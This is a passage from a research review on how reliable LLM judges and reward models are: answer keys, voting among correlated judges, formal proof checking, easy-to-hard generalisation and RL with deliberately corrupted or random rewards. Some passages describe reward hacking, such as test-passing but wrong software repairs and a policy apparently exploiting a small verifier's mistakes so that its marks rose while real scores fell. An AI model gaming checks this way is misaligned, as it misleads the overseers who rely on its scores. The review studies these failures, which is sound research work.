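| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 59.1 | 30.1 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 83.4 | 10.3 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer | 77.6 | 58.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 55.5 | 25.6 | 0.30 |
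| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 92.7 | 17.0 | 0.76 |

Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B was close to chance when judging its own answers. Opus did much better overall, but its kappa was at most 0.09 on comparisons between materials and on trends over time. With the key, its kappa rose to about 0.9 on both. So a leading 2026 model can be near chance on a task only because it lacks information.

The retrieved material hardly helped Opus because it contained at most eight passages, which cannot confirm a median across hundreds of devices. One set-up queried the database directly, and its material also included the queries and their results. Seeing these cut the share of wrong answers Opus accepted from 46.6 to 26.0 per cent. For example, it detected that a query had computed a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, Opus accepted only 0.8 per cent of the wrong answers.

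### Easy and hard tool-use tasks

Judges may not make good use of a true answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found this for tasks that require a model to call software tools in the right order. The test has 3,808 tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions state the request more vaguely but keep the same correct sequence of calls, so difficulty here means ambiguity more than demanding reasoning.

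Five models produced sequences of calls, and six judges scored them with and without the true sequence. A program also scored each one by comparing it with the true sequence. Both gave four marks between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. The judges could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement on one mark is

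1 − |program's mark − judge's mark|

so a judge that gives 0.5 where the program gives 0.75 gets 0.75. The published figure is the average over all marks and tasks, as a percentage. The table shows two judges' agreement with the program on sequences by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Difficulty | With the true answer | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 94.2 | 91.2 | +3.0 |
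| QwQ-32B | Medium | 90.8 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.1 | 76.6 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 85.9 | 91.9 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 83.3 | 87.6 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 78.7 | 78.2 | +0.5 |

Seeing the true answer helped QwQ most on the hard tasks, possibly because it settles what a vague request meant. It lowered Gemini's agreement on the easy and medium tasks. On sequences by the stronger Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered Gemini's agreement at every level.

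Part of this pattern may come from the measure and the prompt. Agreement is not corrected for chance, and a judge that always gave full marks would score exactly the program's average mark. The prompt without the true answer had judges start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, average agreement on Llama 3.1 8B's hard tasks rose by 4.1 points, more than half of QwQ's gain from the true answer. For the three strongest generators, the change added at most 1 point.

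Seeing any reference, or the prompt that came with it, may have made Gemini mark more harshly. This seems likelier than Verma and colleagues' suggestion that Gemini followed the true sequence too closely and penalised other orders that would have worked equally well. The program also penalises any call that is out of place, so Gemini would have had to be stricter than the program. In a control experiment with Llama 3.3 70B's sequences, the team replaced the true answer with one from a different task, and Gemini's agreement on the medium and hard tasks did not change. If Gemini had been comparing closely, an irrelevant reference should have made its marks much less accurate.

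### Running code and checking proofs

Reference answers take a lot of work to produce, and the hardest problems, such as open research questions, often have none. Each of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions took about an hour to write and verify with its answer. Even when a reference answer exists, it may not be enough. GPT-5 accepted wrong proofs of two olympiad problems despite having a reference solution. Tools can supply evidence about an answer without revealing the correct one.

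Suppose a program should return the second-largest distinct value in a list. It sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. For the list 1, 2, 3 it correctly returns 2, but for 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 instead of 3. A judge that can run the program sees these outputs without tracing the code. Someone still has to think of testing a list with a repeated value and know the right output for it.

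Test suites often lack the input that would expose a mistake. Gupta and Joshi's survey of reward errors cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. On 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests written by language models can have the opposite fault. In the same audit, 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the correct repair.

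A formal proof checker such as Lean covers every case instead of a sample of inputs, and it spares the judge from having to find the one bad step in a long argument. But it certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that x² − 3x + 1 is never negative when x is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is false, because x = 1 gives −1. But if the translation into Lean treats every quantity as a natural number, Lean replaces any negative result of a subtraction with 0. The expression is then never negative, so Lean accepts a proof of the false claim.

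Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean test sets that found such mismatches, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. They also mention a system that translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 per cent were correct. A person or a language-model judge must still decide whether a formal statement matches the problem, though this is usually a much shorter task than checking the proof.

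### Voting among judges

Developers can also ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two are right:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right about 73 per cent of the time. Three identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority vote stays at 60 per cent.

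Voting can also fail to help when some problems are harder than others. If each of three judges is right 90 per cent of the time on half the problems and 30 per cent on the rest, their average accuracy is again 60 per cent. Even if their errors on any given problem are independent, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time on the easy half but only 21.6 per cent on the hard half, for an average of 59.4 per cent. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it lowers accuracy on problems the judges usually get wrong.

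*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges are from independence. The nine judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, they had to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels for each pair counted as the correct answer.

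For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. The average correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts it into an equivalent number of independent votes,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. As more judges with the same average correlation join, the number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never exceeds it.

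Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, but independently. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real panel and 71.8 per cent for its best member. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped.

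The human majority is a weak standard for many of these items, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. Nine models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected. But the result was similar on RewardBench pairs, which have clearer labels. The panel had 1.99 effective votes on those pairs and was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best single judge. Developers can't know in advance which judge is best without trusted labels, so a panel can still protect them from choosing a poor one.

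Kohli did not test problems near the limit of the models' ability. AgentJudgeBench comes somewhat closer to doing so. On its hard tasks, six judges working without the true answer together reached 79.5 per cent agreement, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best judge alone.

Agreement among judges is also poor evidence of accuracy when they share gaps in knowledge with the model they are judging. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls this shared ignorance. A GPT judge may approve a clinical error in another GPT model's text because both models learned the same mistake. Of the 49 studies in the review, 27 used only GPT models as judges and 13 involved no human experts.

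The review argues for this danger but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The danger is consistent with a simple model in which a judge checks an answer against its own solution and so accepts any mistake it shares with the generator. A judge from another company may still share the generator's mistakes. In Kohli's main experiment, the two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

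## Whether judges trained on easy problems work on hard ones

People can label easy problems reliably, and a reward model can learn from those labels. If it could then judge problems that people cannot label, developers would not need trusted answers to those problems. Researchers call this ability easy-to-hard generalization.

How well a reward model trained on easy problems judges hard ones should depend on what it learns from the easy labels. If it learns a general skill, such as checking whether one line of an argument follows from the last, its accuracy should decline slowly as problems get harder. If the labels only bring out what the base model (the language model it was built from) already knows, its accuracy should fall to chance on problems at about the limit of the base model's ability. A decline alone doesn't show which of these happened, because judges without this training also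 do worse on harder problems.

### Training on the easier levels of MATH

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, argued that judges trained on easy problems can work on hard ones. They used the MATH collection, 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and supplied solutions only for the easy problems. They tested their models on 500 other problems, 238 of them easy and 262 hard.

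Both the generators and the reward models were versions of Llemma, an open mathematical language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The main type of reward model was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Its training labels came from either PRM800K, a dataset labeled by people, or Math-Shepherd, a dataset labeled automatically.

Sun and colleagues expected checking to transfer to hard problems better than solving does, because a hard problem often breaks down into ordinary steps that the solver has to find but the reward model only has to check. In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The generator answered 36 metres 139 times, a result of dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units, and gave the correct answer, 10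 metres, 99 times. A majority vote would therefore have chosen 36 metres. The team instead used weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for each answer, and 10 metres won with a total of 23.7 to 11.3.

A separate experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to check answers it would struggle to find. The task involved Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route can be hard to find but is easy to check link by link. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that two reward models built from a 1-billion-parameter language model reached 98.0 and 99.3 per cent accuracy on test examples. However, a route contains everything needed to check it, as a pair of prime factors does, and most answers to hard questions do not.

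On MATH, the 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5 per cent when a reward model chose among 1,024 solutions per problem. A generator of that size trained on easy problems had reached at most 46.0 per cent with a majority vote over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

They also used the reward model in training, with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy in per cent. In the rows with a reward model, an answer key still supplied rewards on the easy problems, but the reward model alone graded the hard ones.

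| Step labels | Reward in training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None (starting policy) | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Human | Answer key, easy problems only | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Human | Answer key, all levels | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| Human | Reward model trained on easy problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| Automatic | None (starting policy) | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
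| Automatic | Answer key, easy problems only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Automatic | Answer key, all levels | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| Automatic | Reward model trained on easy problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Supervision on easy problems alone thus did better than an answer key for every level. But the supervision on easy problems rewarded each step, while the answer key checked only the final answer, so the result does not show how a reward model trained on easy problems compares with one trained on all levels.

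The differences on hard problems are also small. With human labels, the policy trained with the reward model solved 39 of the 262 hard problems, compared with 37 for the policy trained only on easy problems with an answer key. With automatic labels, they solved 42 and 40. A difference of two problems could easily be luck. Most of the improvement over the starting policy was on easy problems, where the answer key was available. The results for choosing among solutions are therefore better evidence than the training results that judges trained on easy problems work on hard ones.

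### How hard the hard problems were

The easy and hard MATH problems may be too close in difficulty for a demanding test, since the split falls between levels 3 and 4 of the same scale. Training on easy problems did not seem to hurt the generators much either. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained only on easy solutions from PRM800K solved 12.2 per cent of the hard problems, compared with 9.9 per cent for one trained on all levels. If solving also transfers from easy to hard problems here, a reward model's success on the hard ones is weak evidence that checking transfers better than solving.

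The gains also depended on problems that the generator sometimes solved. With enough attempts, it solved nearly every level 1 problem, but many level 5 problems remained unsolved, leaving no correct solution for a reward model to pick. Since the generators and reward models came from the same base models, the experiment could not show whether judging falls to chance on problems the base model cannot solve.

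Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on programming. They trained a reward model only on introductory problems, then had it choose among 16 programs written by the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The test had 100 introductory problems, 300 of the kind set in job interviews, and 100 from competitions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Program chosen | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
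|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 19.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| The reward model's choice | 30.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| A correct one whenever there is one | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

The reward model covered 44 per cent of the distance between random and perfect choice on introductory problems, and 42 per cent on interview problems, where only about one program in 20 was correct. On competition problems, it beat random choice by one problem out of 100, which is too small a difference to conclude much from.

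Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested wider gaps, using school and college questions. One of their methods resembles a reward model. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activations, gives each answer option a score, and the highest score wins. The team compared training on easy questions, training on hard questions and no training, always testing on hard questions. Their measure is

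share of the gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. The share was usually between 70 and 100 per cent across their methods. It fell as the gap widened. When the training examples were in the prompt, the share recovered on college science questions was 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples and 57 per cent with third-grade ones.

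A model trained on easy questions can recover most of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on hard questions, yet still have low accuracy. If the untrained model scores 50 per cent and the one trained on hard questions scores 55, recovering 80 per cent of the gap means a score of 54. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this works at any level of difficulty. If so, the method should fail on questions whose answers the model does not know. The team says its results may not apply to questions that people cannot label reliably however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific ones.

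### Choosing from many answers and judging a close pair

A reward model can improve the choice among many answers even if it is often wrong about individual pairs. In the robot problem, suppose a verifier accepts 60 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 60 per cent. It would accept about 59 of the 99 correct solutions and 56 of the 139 wrong ones that gave 36 metres, so the correct answer would narrowly win on average.

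Sun and colleagues also tested how accurately the 7-billion-parameter reward models told correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a set with equal numbers of each. The process reward model scored 63.5 per cent, the model trained on final answers scored 71.7 per cent, and the model trained on both scored 74.4 per cent. The paper does not report these scores by level, or whether the team balanced the set as a whole or problem by problem.

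The difference matters because most correct solutions are to easy problems. Suppose the team balanced the set only as a whole, and the policy's accuracy was the same as before reinforcement learning with human labels. A rule that accepts every solution to an easy problem and rejects every solution to a hard one would then score about 62.5 per cent. The process reward model scored only slightly higher, so its score could come largely from recognising which problems are hard. The 74.4 per cent score is harder to explain this way.

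Reward models can do well on ordinary pairs and still miss small errors. In Son and colleagues' Korean test, two reward models, OffsetBias and FsfairX, chose the better answer in 89.1 and 90.2 per cent of pairs written by different models. When 54 answers with planted false information were each paired with their original, the reward models chose the original only 23 and 21 times. That is slightly below the 27 expected from guessing, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37. Neither reward model was trained only on easy problems, but the experiment shows that a high score on obvious pairs can be a poor guide to accuracy on close ones.

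In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model as a reward model on easy Raven matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. They then measured its pairwise accuracy on much harder puzzles. It chose the correct answer 75 per cent of the time, clearly better than chance.

Other results from the same paper are a reason for caution. Clymer and colleagues found that a reward model trained to judge Python programming scored 84 per cent on American history questions, partly because it preferred text that a language model can easily predict. Even the better training methods scored close to or below chance on six of the 15 most difficult changes between training and test data. Harder questions do not explain all of these failures. In one dataset, for example, the prompt offers the model 100 dollars to answer wrongly.

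To separate poor transfer from a lack of ability, Clymer and colleagues divide a reward model's accuracy by the accuracy it reaches after training on up to 650 examples of the target task. If a model scores 55 per cent after easy training and 90 per cent after target training, it probably has the ability, but easy training did not bring it out. If it scores about 55 per cent either way, the limit is more likely to be the base model's ability. But the ratio does not correct for guessing, so in the first case a coin toss would have a ratio of 0.56.

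### Judging mathematics above the training level

Later work on process reward models reports scores at several levels of difficulty, although it does not measure pairwise accuracy. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Guessing scores well below 50 because the judge has to name the exact step.

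One of the reward models tested this way has 7 billion parameters and, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), was trained only on PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH. The table compares it with judges that had no such training, with scores from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the last two columns cover olympiad-level ones.

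| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The trained model's score declines steadily as problems get harder than those it was trained on. It stays within about a point of GPT-4o on MATH and OlympiadBench but falls 9 points behind on Omni-MATH. So difficulty alone probably accounts for most of the decline from MATH to OlympiadBench, while the further decline on Omni-MATH may also reflect the limits of training on easier problems. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length, drops much less, which suggests that a stronger judge could have avoided most of the errors. Some of the olympiad labels may be wrong, as *ProcessBench* acknowledges, but o1-mini's score of 82.4 suggests that this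 explains only a limited share of the errors.

Other reward models dropped much further. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 48.9 on GSM8K, 34.1 on MATH and 9.8 on OlympiadBench. The paper's own model of the same size, trained only on MATH problems labelled by a different method, matched a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork on olympiad problems. The quality of labels on easy problems therefore seems to affect how well judging transfers to hard ones. Scores on easy problems may not show this difference. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that most of the process reward models it compared did about equally well on GSM8K, but its own did much better than the rest on OlympiadBench.

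In these results, accuracy seems to decline slowly rather than fall to chance, but the results do not include how often each base model could solve the problems. If problems the base model cannot solve become more common at each level, a steady decline in the average could hide a sharp fall on those problems. Testing this would require measuring pairwise accuracy on problems grouped by the base model's success rate, including problems it never solves, with a stronger model writing the correct answers.

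### When something else stands out more than truth

A judge trained on easy problems may also learn to pick the answer people believe instead of the correct one. On easy problems these are usually the same answer, so training on them doesn't teach the judge which to pick when they differ. On problems that people get wrong, a judge that follows popular belief would pick the wrong answer.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on data where a feature other than truth stood out. They trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. In each pair they altered one randomly chosen solution, for example by adding punctuation or having a character in the prompt agree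 with it. They also used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

No method that Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable under these conditions, including probes trained on easy labels. They argue that earlier experiments were too optimistic because the data seldom contained such a feature and every question had a definite answer. When they mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false, the methods should have given the opinions middling scores but did not reliably do so. Combining easy labels with methods that need no labels helped only partly.

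The test was severe in some ways. Comparing two numbers differs far more from solving a word problem than level 3 of MATH does from level 4, and the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, could not reason in writing before giving a verdict. A process reward model trained on a wide range of easy solutions might be harder to distract. But Sun and colleagues did not test this, because their easy and hard problems came from the same collection and they added nothing to make wrong answers more attractive.

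## Experiments that train on deliberately corrupted rewards

According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy improves whenever J is above 0 and gets worse only when J is below 0, so a judge barely better than chance would be good enough to train on. Researchers can test this by starting with a reliable check, such as a set of unit tests, and reversing a known share of its verdicts at random. Because the reversals don't depend on an answer's style or content, these experiments separate the effect of accuracy from the biases of real judges.

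### Crossing the boundary at J = 0

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs, using GRPO on 10,239 problems and sampling eight programs for each. They marked every program with unit tests, then changed some of the verdicts at random, separately for each program. They trained for 1,410 updates, or two passes through the problems, with no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of 594 other problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent.

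| Correct programs accepted, per cent | Wrong programs accepted, per cent | J | Problems solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 20.8 |

Training changed direction at J = 0, as the equation predicts. With J at 0.3, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 65 per cent, the policy made 23 or 40 per cent of the gain it made with clean rewards, depending on the kind of error. Accuracy rose throughout training in every run with a positive J, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped too early to see where the runs would end, so it is unknown whether the policy would eventually have caught up.

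The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. They differ by 1.4 points, or about 8 of the 594 problems, so the comparison needs repeating. Rad and colleagues link the difference to how fast the last errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts that the verifier that never rejects a correct program should do better, and it did worse here.

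The equation predicts the observed order early in training. If the policy solves every problem 12.8 per cent of the time, the verifier that only makes false rejections gives an average update about 2.3 times larger. But by the same calculation, that verifier gives the same average update as the one at J = 0.7, which produced nearly twice the gain. The small groups probably explain the mismatch. A verifier that accepts only 30 per cent of correct programs would accept nothing in about 73 per cent of groups of eight, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

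Accuracy also collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the equation implies. The average update at the start should have been less than a third the size of that in the 14.6 per cent run. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and rose by only 1.8 points in the 14.6 per cent run. Rad and colleagues suspect that a worsening policy writes longer answers that exceed the length limit. Their software gives these answers no reward, which adds false rejections and lowers J further. A judge slightly below chance could therefore do more damage than its J implies.

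### Reversing all the verdicts on a question

A much-cited result seems to show far greater tolerance. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of mathematics questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. Although J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85 per cent after training on clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey gives these figures, add that the model failed to learn at 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

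Reversing every verdict on a question is a mild kind of error for its rate, for a reason that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out for GRPO. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, reversing all eight verdicts turns the advantages of +1.7 and −0.6 into −1.7 and +0.6. If this happens to a share f of groups, then

average advantage = (1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

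where A is the advantage with clean rewards. At 40 per cent, the average push is a fifth of the clean one but still points the right way. If all eight answers are wrong, reversing the verdicts still gives all of them the same reward, so the policy doesn't change.

On hard problems, reversing verdicts on separate answers slows learning more than reversing them for whole groups, because it rewards a few wrong answers in groups that contain no correct one. With 10 per cent of verdicts reversed, the equation gives learning 1.25 times slower than with clean rewards on a problem that the policy solves half the time, with either kind of error. On a problem it solves 2 per cent of the time, learning is still 1.25 times slower if the errors affect whole groups, but about 2.9 times slower if they affect separate answers.

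Real judges' errors probably fall between these patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a 0.53 correlation, though shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. But complete reversal would require a judge to separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly and then prefer the incorrect ones. A judge that can't solve a problem is more likely to be wrong about some answers and right about others.

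### Whole groups and single answers compared

Plesner and colleagues trained models, mainly Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python tasks with three unit tests each, and tested them on 90 others. The score is the average share of tests passed, with −0.25 for an answer without a code block. It was 0.487 before training. The next table shows scores late in training, averaged over four to six runs, when the team reversed all the test results for a random share of groups, drawing new groups each time.

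| Groups reversed, per cent | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.355 |

With up to 20 per cent noise, the score fell by less than a point, although the margin of error allows for a drop of nearly 3 points. At 40 per cent, the policy's first attempts were less reliable, but it could still solve as many problems within 16 attempts as it could after clean training. This suggests that the noise made the policy less consistent but left it able to solve the problems.

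Errors in separate answers lowered scores more than errors in whole groups. With 10 per cent of verdicts reversed, the best score fell by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B when all three test results for an answer were reversed together. It fell by 4.6 and 3.0 points when individual test results were reversed, and by less than a point for both models when whole groups were reversed. Most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs, but the direction agrees with the calculation for hard problems.

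*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also reversed verdicts independently. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. It also left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

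Llama's collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiment may also be partly due to unstable training. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reached best scores of 0.643 to 0.678 with various shares of groups reversed, compared with 0.658 for clean rewards. But even with clean rewards, its score fell to 0.505 by the end of training. If Llama is hard to train even without noise, its collapse is weak evidence of how much noise training in general can withstand.

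Plesner and colleagues also replaced the random errors with those of a language model, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter one, the score reached 0.704 early and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's marks for the policy's programs kept rising.

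Both verifiers recognised more than 90 per cent of passing results, but the smaller one was less often right when it accepted a result. Plesner and colleagues point out that they measured each verifier on programs from the policy it had trained, so the comparison does not show which property of the small verifier caused the plateau. They also did only one run with each verifier. Still, one would expect scores to fall while marks rose if the policy had learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, which it can't do with random errors.

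### Gains from rewards that contain no information

At J = 0 in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the late score was poor and varied greatly between runs, but the best score in each run averaged 0.599, well above the 0.487 before training. In a related run, also at J = 0, separate coin tosses decided whether to reject all the passing results in a group and whether to accept all the failing ones. The score still peaked at 0.781.

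The likely explanation is the penalty for leaving out code, which the team never reversed. Early answers often ran out of space before they reached any code. The policy could therefore score higher by learning to finish its answers, even though the test results no longer showed which programs were correct.

The best-known case of this kind is harder to explain. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models also improved substantially with rewards for format alone and with rewards for incorrect answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

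Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue strengthens the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Plesner and colleagues show mathematically how clipping can have an effect even when the reward is random. In their set-up, clipping applies once a token's probability falls below 0.8 times or rises above 1.28 times its starting value. If rewards are reversed half the time, training on average doesn't push the probability either way within these limits, but pushes it back towards them when it is outside.

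A token that the policy already chooses 90 per cent of the time can rise to at most 1.11 times that probability, so it never reaches the upper clipping limit. A rare token can easily exceed the limit, and training then pushes it back down. Random rewards could therefore favour what the policy already tends to write, which would raise accuracy if that usually leads to correct answers. The 6-point improvement when *Noise-corrected GRPO* restored clipping fits this explanation, but the reward in that experiment still contained some information.

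Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.60 per cent of the time, and Llama3.1-8B 3.80 per cent. On a new test that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. But AIME problems are harder than most in MATH-500, so difficulty may also have contributed.

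*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it found that clipping had too small an effect to drive learning and that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family. It attributes these gains to the strength of the base model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards improved both models on two kinds of logic task that they were already suited to, but did not help Llama with mathematics or either model with harder logic problems.

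The evidence for memorisation is strong for this model and this test, but memorisation alone does not explain how a random reward brings out the memorised answers. Clipping could explain this by strengthening useful behaviour the model already had, which may have come from memorisation, general ability or both. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether clipping has a strong enough effect. The experiments also used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

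Wrong rewards can still do harm. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was replaced and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. An experiment described as using only wrong answers may therefore reward some correct ones.

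### Why a gain does not show that the reward taught anything

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement from training on it must come from knowledge the policy already had and the way training changes the policy. The 21.4 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 with random rewards are therefore a baseline for judging other rewards. Rewards based on the correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points, which is 7.7 points above that baseline. If a near-chance judge had produced a gain of 22 points in the same set-up, only 0.6 points of it would be evidence that its verdicts had helped.

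This also weakens the result from reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could exceed 70 per cent when the reward depended only on phrases such as "First, I need to", without any check of the answer. With the reversed rewards, it reached 72.02 per cent. A model that goes from 4.82 to over 70 per cent without learning which answers are right probably had most of the ability already and only needed to use it in a form that the test could score.

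However, the same model failed to learn when half the questions had reversed rewards. The rewards at 40 per cent therefore evidently helped, even if only by steering the policy towards a way of answering it already knew. Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0 gained only 0.6 points, which is further evidence that random rewards do not reliably raise scores. Because the effect of random rewards depends so much on the model and the task, an experiment with a weak reward needs its own control run with a random reward.

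### Few runs on hard prompts

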